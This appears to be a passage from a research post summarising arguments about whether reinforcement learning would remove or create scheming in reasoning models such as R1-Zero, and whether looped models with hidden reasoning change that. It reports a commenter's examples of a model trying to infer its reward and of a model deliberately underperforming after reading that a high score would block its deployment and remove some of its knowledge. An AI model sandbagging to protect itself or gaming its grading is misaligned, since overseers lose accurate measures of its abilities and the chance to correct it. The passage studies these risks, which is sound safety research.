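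Roger turns this into a prediction about a model that begins its reasoning with a short scheming passage. If the model got about as much reinforcement learning as R1-Zero had, with a mild length penalty, he thinks it 75% likely that training would not remove the scheming. One reason is slack, and the other is that GRPO explores poorly. GRPO compares the outputs for the same question with one another, so if all 16 open with a similar passage, the comparison reveals little about how the model would do without one.

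The 75% applies to that particular experiment, and Roger says he is often more confident in the general claim behind such a prediction. It also concerns only whether training would remove existing scheming. A very weak speed penalty doesn't make training produce a schemer.

### Other reasons why R1-Zero might not scheme

Roger's main alternative explanation is that pre-training gives written reasoning a human-like starting point. A model trained on human text rarely predicts a character who works very hard at maths problems while secretly planning a takeover. Reinforcement learning adds little information to this starting point. He estimates that a few megabytes of transcripts are enough to turn a base model into a reasoning model, compared with terabytes of parameters from pre-training. Most of those megabytes teach methods for solving problems. R1 was probably trying as hard as it could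 after ten of its roughly 10,000 training steps, so learning what to aim for took perhaps a few kilobytes.

However, reinforcement learning can make the reasoning text less like human writing. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek dealt with this in the later R1 by alternating supervised and reinforcement learning. Roger still expects reasoning to stay close enough to human language for other models to tell what it is about.

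His second explanation is that the same parameters produce short reasoning, long reasoning and the final answer. He thinks a model will usually have a similar character in all three, though training could make them differ. If short reasoning leaves little time for scheming and is therefore benign, long reasoning will tend to be benign too. A speed penalty on short reasoning could therefore restrain scheming even when the model has many steps available. Roger predicts with 80% confidence that training a model to scheme when it reasons and behave well when it doesn't takes at least 1.5 times as many samples as training only the scheming.

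He also thinks current rewards do little to favour schemers, because a model seldom knows how its trainers will grade it. Training can therefore more easily teach it to try hard in the right way than to work out the grading and exploit it. For these reasons, he has lowered his estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to about 15% for the first AI systems that make alignment research ten times faster. The lower figure accounts for whatever countermeasures people take.

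A commenter who had helped write a study of scheming in OpenAI models strongly disagreed. One model in that study tried at great length to guess what the reward looked like. Its awareness of its situation grew during reinforcement learning, and its reasoning became harder to read. The commenter thinks R1 doesn't scheme because its training tasks are too short to give it hidden long-term goals. Developers are working to make training tasks longer.

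Roger replied that many of the examples came from tasks designed to tempt the model into breaking rules, whereas schemers should scheme in ordinary tasks too. The commenter pointed to a test that gave the model no goal. The model found a document saying that a high score would block its deployment and lead to the removal of some of its knowledge, and it then did worse on purpose. Roger counted this among the strongest evidence for scheming, though he didn't think it made much difference overall. Neither suggested that a shortage of serial steps was limiting these models.

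### What would carry over to loops

The human-like starting point carries over least well. It shapes written reasoning because the model chooses every token from those it has learned to expect in text. The model makes no such choice between loops. Ouro comes closest, since its pre-training scores a prediction after every loop, but the score depends only on the next token, not on whether the state represents a thought a person might have.

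Another commenter made a related objection to Roger's argument about ordinary transformers, saying that human-like text may be only the "frosting" on silent computation unlike human thought. The strange methods that language models use for addition are an example. Roger accepted that a forward pass can be alien. His argument requires only that the written steps be human-like, because he thinks powerful scheming probably takes more serial steps than one pass of a current model contains. Loops weaken that last assumption slightly if the effective depth stays near that of an ordinary large model, and much more if serial computation can run from token to token without going through text.

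Roger admits that this part of his argument depends on how AI develops. In 2025 he called attempts to make models reason in hidden states very underwhelming. He thought people might use such reasoning to save money within a few years, but did not expect it to become very inhuman.

The claim that reinforcement learning adds little information also applies to looped models, because a right-or-wrong reward contains no more information when the model loops. The small amount of information limits how far reinforcement learning can move a model from where pre-training left it. R1-Zero started from written reasoning that people could inspect. A looped model's hidden reasoning also starts from pre-training, but nobody can read it to check whether it starts out benign.

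Shared parameters are the explanation that best applies to looped models, which use the same block in every loop. Roger expects short and long reasoning to be alike even without a human-like starting point. The similarity isn't guaranteed, because the state changes between loops and the same parameters can act differently on different states. To test it with a version of his experiment, one could train a looped model to behave well with few loops and scheme with many, and measure how many more samples this takes than training it only to scheme.
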